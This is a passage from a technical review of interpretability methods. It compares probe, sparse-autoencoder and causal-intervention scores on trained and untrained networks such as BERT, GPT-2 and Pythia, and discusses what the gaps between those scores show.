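The baseline B could also be the activations of an untrained copy. The result would then measure what the trained network's activations add to the untrained ones, without penalizing the trained network for discarding information. A score of zero would be good evidence that training added nothing the probe could use. A small positive score would be harder to interpret, because a second set of random activations might also help the probe. Replacing the zeros with activations from another untrained copy would control for that.

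### Switching weights off instead of adding a probe

A conventional probe adds new weights on top of the network. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead searched for a part of the network that already performs the task, by switching off some of the network's weights and leaving the others unchanged.

The search gives each weight a mask Z, which multiplies it by a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Gradient descent needs small changes to have small effects, so it cannot search directly over masks that are only ever 0 or 1. Cao and colleagues therefore drew a random number U between 0 and 1 for each mask and computed

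S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β)
Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β controls how sharply the mask switches, and θ is the number that the search adjusts. Raising θ makes the mask more likely to be on. Because of the stretching in the second line, Z is exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. The search minimises the error on the labels plus a penalty for the share of masks that are not zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), a more recent application of the method, rounds every mask to 0 or 1 before using the subnetwork.

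In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used one mask for each neuron in BERT, or about 55,000 on-off choices. They compared this method with a conventional probe that has a hidden layer and about 1.2 million adjustable weights. They tested both on trained BERT, on a copy with random layers but trained embeddings, and on a fully random copy. Scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the third.

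| Task | Probe | Trained | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Hidden layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

They summarise the subnetwork probe as more accurate than the conventional one on trained models and less accurate on random ones. The first claim holds for all three tasks, but the second is clearly true only for named entities in the fully random network. For parts of speech, the subnetwork probe did slightly better on both random copies.

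The choice of probe changes the training gap for named entities, as it did for the Othello board. On the same two networks, the gap is 57 points with one probe and 32 with the other. Almost all of that difference comes from the random copy's score.

The subnetwork probe still learns from labels. Cao and colleagues search for the masks and also train a small classifier to turn the masked network's output into an answer. They report high accuracy on parts of speech and parsing with as few as 72 mask bits, one for each large matrix in BERT, but that count excludes the classifier.

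The method can also show which layers a task relies on. In trained BERT, the surviving weights for parts of speech were concentrated in lower layers than those for parsing, which were in turn lower than those for named entities. With random layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly, which is evidence that training produced the ordering.

### The same states under altered rules

Random tags test whether a probe can memorise. For claims about world models, the bigger worry is that the probe computes the answer itself. A network's activations might contain only a list of moves or instructions, and a flexible probe could learn to work out the current state from that list.

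Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each program came after five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after the program ran. The training text never showed the grid partway through running a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

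They then probed for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it after each instruction. Combined accuracy was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for one with two. Accuracy could rise with the probe's flexibility because the model stored these facts in a complicated form, or because the probe was partly running the program itself.

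To separate the two explanations, Jin and Rinard kept the model's activations and changed what the instructions mean. In an invented example, "move" might turn the robot right and "turn right" might move it forward. Running the same programs under the new rules gives labels for training a new probe. If the activations hold only a list of instructions, the new probe should learn to interpret that list about as well as a probe trained under the old rules. If the activations already encode the robot's state under the old rules, the new probe should do worse.

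The new probes were less accurate, so the activations fit the real rules better than the alternatives. This comparison is fair only if the alternative rules are about as hard to follow as the originals. The prompt also contains the grids that the real rules produce, which could help a probe for the original labels even if the model had learned nothing. Probing an untrained copy of the model on the same programs would measure that advantage.

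This test is particularly useful when an earlier checkpoint makes a poor baseline. In the Karel experiment, the labels depend on the programs the model writes. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program of nine identical instructions for every prompt, so a probe could easily predict the robot's situation, and its score had almost nothing to do with what the model had learned about Karel.

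### When control tasks and random networks disagree

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a case in which control tasks and random networks gave conflicting results, although both are supposed to identify probes that learn too much from their labels.

Their probe is a prompt for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a sentence followed by the word in question and had it predict a special label token next. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix, 200 vectors at each layer that act like extra words before the text. They compared this probe with a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, on real parts of speech and on random tags.

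| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the random network, the prompt barely beats the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. By this standard it learns the least from its labels and is the best of the three probes, but it is the worst by selectivity. The linear probe ranks above the probe with a hidden layer by both standards.

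Li, Cotterell and Sachan trace the conflict to the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone, since no network can have learned random tags. If that were true, the choice of network would not matter, but all three probes did far worse on the random tags when GPT-2's weights were random too. The prompt's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Accuracy on a control task therefore also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations.

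This is a sound objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on accuracy on the control task varying with the network, even though they wrote that only the probe can learn such a task.

The prompt's low score on random GPT-2 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that the prefix works by steering the network's own layers, which it cannot do when those layers are random. The prompt may therefore fail on the random network but still learn a great deal from its labels on the trained one. Its score of 74.5% on random tags is direct evidence that it can. For any probe that works through the network's layers, including subnetwork probes, a low score on a random network does not show that the probe would learn little from its labels on the trained one.

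The other random scores in this experiment also seem low. A probe that recovered only the word's identity should get most parts of speech right, as Zhang and Bowman's word baseline did, but the probe with a hidden layer scored 47.9%. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained every probe for a single pass through the data, which may not have been enough for random activations. More training might narrow the training gaps, but it probably wouldn't remove the conflict over the prompt.

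### Controls for position in a chain of reasoning

Hewitt and Liang's random tags guard against one shortcut, memorising words. A probe may use different shortcuts on other data, and the control has to match them. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering.

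They copied the activations from each step of the written reasoning, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations alone and tested it on held-out questions. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random recovering example above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

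Copying works more often for early positions in the reasoning than for late ones, so a probe could score above 0.5 by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two control tasks to check for this. The origin control gives every example at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the examples at each position, which keeps the success rate at every position but breaks the link between each label and its activations.

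| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control addresses the objection more directly because it preserves the actual shortcut instead of an artificial one. A probe that can use only the success rate at each position scores about 0.55, so position explains little of the real result. The real probe did better than this control on every task in both models, though the margin was very small for Qwen on a set of causal judgement questions, where its probe scored 0.52.

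Shuffling labels across questions also removes any link between a question and its labels. Some questions may be easy enough that copying from almost any position works, and a probe could do well by identifying those questions, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones in the same chain. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this, because it would keep each question's success rate and randomise only which steps are labelled successful.

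## Sparse autoencoders and causal alignment on random networks

Probes, concept vectors and dissection scores start from concepts that people chose and labelled. Sparse autoencoders instead extract features from the activations without labels, and researchers name the features afterwards. Causal alignment methods test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by changing its activations and checking its output. Both can also give high scores on random networks.

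### Features first, names later

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations x from a few active parts:

z = f(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix W₂ is that latent's direction in activation space. Training brings x̂ close to x and uses no labels. There are usually far more latents than activations, on the theory that networks store features in superposition, where a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. This works if only a few features are active at once.

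Tens of thousands of latents are too many to name by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability scoring. A language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description of the latent. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other texts. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on training. They trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of each of several Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights: the trained model, the model at step 0, a copy with every weight matrix re-randomized to the same mean and variance, and a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings. As a control,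 they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, they gave Llama-3.1-70B texts with some words marked and had it judge whether the marks fell where the latent was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models they rechecked.

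The noise control is easy to beat. It gives every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the activations contain almost no information about the text and no description could predict them. The control therefore works like the chance baseline for a probe, and scoring well above it shows only that the activations depend on the words.

On several measures, the re-randomized copies resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 weights did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomizing preserves the overall size of the trained weights.

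### Latents that follow a single word

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activate each latent. Let pₜ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t (a word or word piece) in the texts that activate it most. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits.

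In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. One latent from a re-randomized network was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

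The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. The relationship between entropy and each latent's score is more useful evidence. In the random versions of the largest model, high-entropy latents, which were active on many different tokens, tended to have low scores. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that a single description fitted a varied set of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that trained and random models differ in a way that the average score does not show.

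The average can hide this difference because a latent that follows one word is easy to describe. A part-of-speech probe can also succeed on an untrained network by recognising words. A suitable raw-input baseline would predict each latent's activity from the current token alone, and a description would be scored only on how much it improves that prediction. Small samples can also miss rare latents. If one latent in a hundred represented something abstract, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time.

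### Why random activations look sparse

Heap and colleagues hypothesize that the input may already be in superposition, which random layers preserve, or that random layers may create or strengthen superposition.

A linear layer preserves the sparse features in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of mostly inactive features, D mixes them into fewer dimensions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + Wε. This changes the mixing matrix from D to WD but leaves z the same. Häberle and Bölcskei describe this property for full-rank linear maps.

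To test nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues built toy data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained sparse autoencoders on the network's inputs and outputs. The input autoencoders used much less activity to reconstruct this data than to reconstruct Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. This difference nearly disappeared at the output, so the random network seemed to produce fairly sparse activations whatever its input. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

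These results make both hypotheses plausible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers. But sparsity created by random layers could explain only why the autoencoders reconstruct the activations well. The high interpretability scores also require the activations to preserve information about the words, so each word must have a consistent embedding.

Two earlier comparisons found clearer effects of training. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and co-authors found in 2023 that automated scores effectively separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, since the gap between trained and random Pythia models was also larger in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and co-authors found that sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better when the transformer was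 trained.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess result comes from the data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so sparse structure in text tends to match concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Another possible reason is that the chess concepts include facts such as "there is a knight on f3", which a network has to infer from a list of moves. A latent that follows a single token in that list would often predict such facts incorrectly, but could still score highly for being easy to describe.

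### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A high score could also come from the autoencoder's size and flexibility. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
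- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each latent is active are random and fixed, while the activation threshold and decoder learn.

The table gives averages over three runs for one type of autoencoder, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B with about 160 latents active at a time. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The probes predict concepts such as sentiment or profession from the one or five most relevant latents. Causal editing tests, for example, whether changing latents can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, without changing its output for the language spoken there.

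| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

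Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so throughout. In their headline comparisons, the frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing against 0.72 for the trained autoencoders, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing against 0.72. In their own significance tests across three layers of two models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the single-latent probe and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equal, because each version had only three runs.

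The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, but a direction that turns 37 degrees toward almost any target can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a direction starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is practically zero. A latent can still learn a substantial part of that feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, a direction could still reach about 0.31 with a target, and causal editing fell only to 0.681.

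Some of the close results come from insensitive measures. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, a frozen decoder scored 0.485 on causal editing even though it explained none of the variance and its probe was at chance. The fully trained version scored 0.527, so the measure could hardly have separated a good autoencoder from a useless one at that layer.

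The probing result has a simpler explanation. Each autoencoder on Gemma has 73,728 latents, and the researchers use the concept's labels to pick the best one. Korznikov and colleagues note that with so many latents, some will match a concept by chance. Selecting a latent this way is another way for a probe to learn from its labels, even though the autoencoder was trained without them.

One objection is that autoencoders may represent a concept with a group of latents. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, and that the gap between trained autoencoders and baselines stays modest with five latents. In the table, however, the trained autoencoder's five-latent probe makes about a quarter fewer errors than the best baseline's.

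Their experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence that good reconstruction does not show an autoencoder has found the true features, because here those features are known. They generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

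Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, but they do not reject the method. They always used a trained language model, so their baselines measure what the autoencoder's training adds, while those of Heap and colleagues measure what the language model's training adds. Running a frozen autoencoder on a random language model would show how much of a score remains without either kind of training.

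### Swapping activations between runs

Interventions seem to avoid these problems because they test how a network uses its activations. An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the network follows a proposed algorithm, and the copied part holds one of the algorithm's variables, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.

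The sentence "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other person. If the researcher copies in this variable from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the network should answer "Ben". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

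The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers transform the activations with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the transformed numbers, then apply φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations. In distributed alignment search, they train φ so that the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

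1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also made the second assumption about BERT. Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for transformers at initialization if one ignores rounding. Since the activations then identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and set the activations so that the network produces it.

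An untrained network fails the fifth assumption, so the evidence about random networks comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task of naming the recipient. Only the two largest models learned the task, but with a flexible map, swaps were 100% accurate on randomly initialized models of every size. On a second task, which asks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, the best map for a random network exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

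The maps did not succeed with every algorithm. For one that merely copies the first input before computing the answer, their score stayed near 50%, even on trained networks. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. The maps for the recipient task also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A perfect score on familiar names can therefore reflect memorisation, so testing on new names is a useful check alongside a random network.

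### What a linear map changes

The proof no longer applies when φ is restricted to linear maps, and trained and untrained networks differ again. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

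This makes linear maps more informative, but only if the network stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, no large pretrained language model was known to use a variable stored non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis in their own experiment but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

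A linear map can also connect two directions that the network does not connect. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. Suppose the gender value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model writes "are" when the number value is above zero. Both words are singular, so both have a number value of −0.5. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees and copy the coordinate (gender + number)/√2 from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence, the number value becomes +0.5 and the model writes "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

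The paper reports finding such features in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A random network may not reveal this error because it may lack a direction that reliably changes the verb, so the trained model could score far higher for a feature it does not use. A better control here is to keep the trained model and test a rule it should not follow, such as choosing "is" or "are" by the subject's gender. If a linear map fits that rule as well as the real one, high swap accuracy is poor evidence that the model uses either rule.

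## What a gap between trained and untrained scores shows

A probe's score on a trained network may be much higher than, about the same as, or lower than its score on an untrained copy. The probe may also score no better than chance on the untrained copy. The table shows how each result bears on the three claims people make from probes, ignoring luck such as an unusual random initialization.

| Result | Decodable from the trained network? | Made more decodable by training? | Used by the network? |
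|---|---|---|---|
| Trained far above untrained | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Both high and close | Yes | No sign of it | Not tested |
| Trained below untrained | Yes, if above chance | No, less decodable for this probe | Not tested |
| Untrained at chance, trained well above | Yes | Yes, for everything above chance | Not tested |

The last column never changes, because no probe score can test use.

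### Reading the four results

A large gap is good evidence for the training claim, but only when using the same probe and number of labels that produced it. For disc colours in Othello, the gap was 6 points with a linear probe and 24 with a more flexible one.

Training may have done something for a concept even when both networks score equally high, because the score can stay the same while the network changes a lot. One of Zhang and Bowman's skip-thought encoders, trained on 63 million sentences, scored 90.6% on parts of speech at its second layer, compared with 90.5% for the same layer of an untrained LSTM. With a tenth of the labels, both scored 85.0%. But the same kind of encoder trained on only one million sentences scored 44.3%. Training can evidently make parts of speech much harder to read, so the encoder trained on 63 million sentences had either kept them readable or made them readable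 again.

The encoder trained on a million sentences also scored 46 points below an untrained one, an extreme case of a negative gap. Its score of 44.3% is still far better than guessing among 45 tags, so parts of speech remained decodable in the weak sense. A negative gap does not show that a network has no use for a concept, because the network may have used the concept in an earlier layer and then dropped it, or stored it in a form that the probe cannot read.

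An untrained score at chance is the strongest evidence that training produced the result, provided that the probe worked. Nanda and colleagues' Othello baseline was probably at chance because the probe had failed to learn. A researcher can check whether a probe works by training it on the same untrained activations to predict something that must be readable from them, such as the identity of the current word.

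The gap is also wider when the probe is tested only on words absent from its training set than when it is tested on familiar words, because random embeddings don't help with new words and the untrained score falls towards chance. Both tests are legitimate, but a paper has to report which one it used. If the trained network also scores at chance, the experiment supports none of the three claims, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent either.

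### How big is a gap?

A probe for parts of speech scored 93.7% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM and 96.4% on their trained language model. The gap is only 2.7 percentage points, but the error rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6%, a 43% reduction. The choice of scale, such as percentage points or share of errors removed, can change which of two concepts has the larger gap. All the trained scores below are for the language model trained on a million sentences.

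| Task and share of labels used | Untrained | Trained | Gap in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all labels | 93.7% | 96.4% | 2.7 | 43% |
| Supertags, all labels | 85.4% | 92.5% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Parts of speech, 1% of labels | 74.5% | 93.8% | 19.3 | 76% |
| Supertags, 1% of labels | 62.0% | 82.8% | 20.8 | 55% |

With all the labels, the gap for supertags is more than twice the gap for parts of speech in points, but only slightly larger as a share of errors. With 1% of the labels, supertags still have the larger gap in points, but parts of speech have by far the larger proportional reduction in errors. Either scale can be appropriate. Points show how many more words the probe will label correctly, while the share of errors is more useful when scores are close to 100%. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports the untrained and trained scores.

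A high untrained score also limits how large the gap can be. If an untrained network reaches 99%, training can add at most one point, however much the network learned. The real ceiling is usually below 100%, because people make labeling mistakes and some examples are ambiguous. Belinkov describes several ways to estimate it, including human performance and a separate model trained directly on the probing task. If the best possible score on parts of speech were 97.5%, an invented figure, Zhang and Bowman's 2.7-point gap would be 71% of the 3.8 points available above the untrained score.

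The steps from chance to raw input to untrained network to trained network also don't reliably measure each ingredient's contribution, because the size of a step can depend on the order in which the ingredients are added. When two ingredients supply the same information, the one added first gets the credit. Suppose that a probe for nouns scores 60% with no input, 88% from the word alone, 85% from its neighbours alone and 95% from both. Adding the word first raises the score by 28 points, but adding it after the neighbours raises it by only 10. Researchers nearly always start from the raw input, so they credit it with any information that training could also have supplied. When two ingredients work only in combination, as the two signs in XOR do, all the credit goes to the one added last.

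### The architecture is part of the model

A defender of probing could object that subtracting the untrained score is unfair. Designers chose the architecture because it suits the data, and it is as much a part of the finished model as the weights are. On this view, a convolutional network that makes edges easy to read before any training represents edges.

A probe can show that a concept is decodable from a network's activations, regardless of how the information came to be there. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) point out in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that this is informative for anyone who plans to build something on the activations. But it does not show that the network learned the concept, since an untrained network can represent edges without having learned to.

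A better version of the objection is that the untrained network is the wrong comparison. Training changes many things at once and, as the skip-thought encoders show, can remove a concept that was readable with random weights. To find out whether a network encodes tense because tense is useful, we would want to compare it with a second network trained the same way on a task where tense is useless.

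Ravichander and colleagues built such networks. The task was inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs cannot use tense to tell the three answers apart, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained a network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They also made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular, then probed all the networks for the property that each set held constant.

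The table gives probe accuracy for an encoder that averages the activations of a BiLSTM over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where it never varies | The same, starting from random word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.8% |

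Making a property useless for the task hardly lowered its probing score. Across four encoders and three properties, the networks trained on ordinary pairs scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.8 points over all 12. Usefulness may raise the score slightly, but by far less than the 20 to 30 points by which most of these scores exceed guessing.

A considerable part of that excess came from the pretrained word embeddings. Without them, the tense score fell by almost 20 points and the other two by 10 and 12. Someone who used the randomly initialized version as a baseline would have found a large gap for a property the task did not require, and might have concluded that the network relies on tense to judge inferences. The gap does reflect learning, but that learning happened when the embeddings were pretrained on a different task.

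The experiment has two weaknesses. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic parser, and the resulting tense labels matched the original probing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. A network could also use tense indirectly, for instance to find the main verb, even if tense alone does not distinguish the answers.

They therefore added an artificial task without these problems. The network was given two strings of the letters a, b and c and had to classify whether they began with the same letter. The first letter was always a or b. In one version, they inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect well above chance whether a string contained a c. When they shrank the encoder, probe accuracy fell but task accuracy did not, which suggests that larger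 networks keep irrelevant information because they have room for it. An untrained LSTM would probably also preserve some trace of the c, so training may not be the reason the network encodes it.

### Equal scores from different directions

Two networks can have similar probe accuracy for different reasons. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, a probe that only counts past and present verbs could reach 95.2%, and one that finds the main verb could reach 100%. If an untrained network supported only the counting and a trained one identified the main verb, the gap between their scores would be at most 4.8 points. On the 4.8% of sentences where the two cues disagree, however, the untrained network's probe would score 0% and the trained network's would score 100%.

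A small gap on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that two networks encode the same thing. A much better test uses examples in which the concept and the features that usually accompany it occur separately. This takes little extra work because the probes need no retraining.

The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one the network relies on. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures how much a direction matters to a network by swapping the direction's value between pairs of inputs and averaging the change in output. It calls a direction "dead weight" if the probe gives it a large weight but swapping its value hardly changes the output. According to the paper, probes without regularization (the usual penalty on large weights) tend to favour such directions.

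*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. It ranks them separately by how closely they align with a probe's weights and by how strongly they affect a language model's choice between "True" and "False". It then alters the latents selected by each ranking, along with random latents as a control. Many latents that the probe relied on had little effect on the model's behaviour. A smaller set affected both the probe and the model.

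### Removing a concept and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always giving the most common label.

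Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they contain, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. To check that the missing property explained the damage, they also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. The table gives results for the last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, BERT got 94% of the words right.

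| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
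| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting them did no harm. Deleting the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 4, and giving the labels back reversed the drop. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. A correlation is hard to detect with only six properties, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property a probe can read may be unimportant at a given layer.

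They also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. The evidence for this is much weaker, because deleting random dimensions caused 82 of the 87 points of damage. BERT could hardly have predicted anything with 738 of its 768 dimensions deleted.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was mostly copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.0% before any deletion. It fell to 33.3% when they deleted information about the 12 parts of speech, but only to 54.6% when they deleted random directions instead. Deleting phrase boundaries now had a slight effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

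A concept can matter to a model even when the training gap is small, and the best evidence for this is the result for parts of speech. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the last layer of BERT did not beat random copies on parts of speech. Yet when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the last layer of the same version of BERT, the model lost a third of its correct predictions. The two experiments used different texts and tags, and the comparison with random copies was small, so the true gap in the last layer may not be zero. Still, we should expect this pattern if a model relies on information that was already easy to read from its input. Most words have a usual part of speech, and BERT can use that information even though a random network would preserve it too.

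How much a model uses a property at each layer doesn't track how well probes can read it there either. When the word was unmasked in BERT's input, probes identified parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing the part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points.

A deletion is harder to interpret when it has no effect than when it has one. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often have several routes to the same output, so one can take over when another fails.

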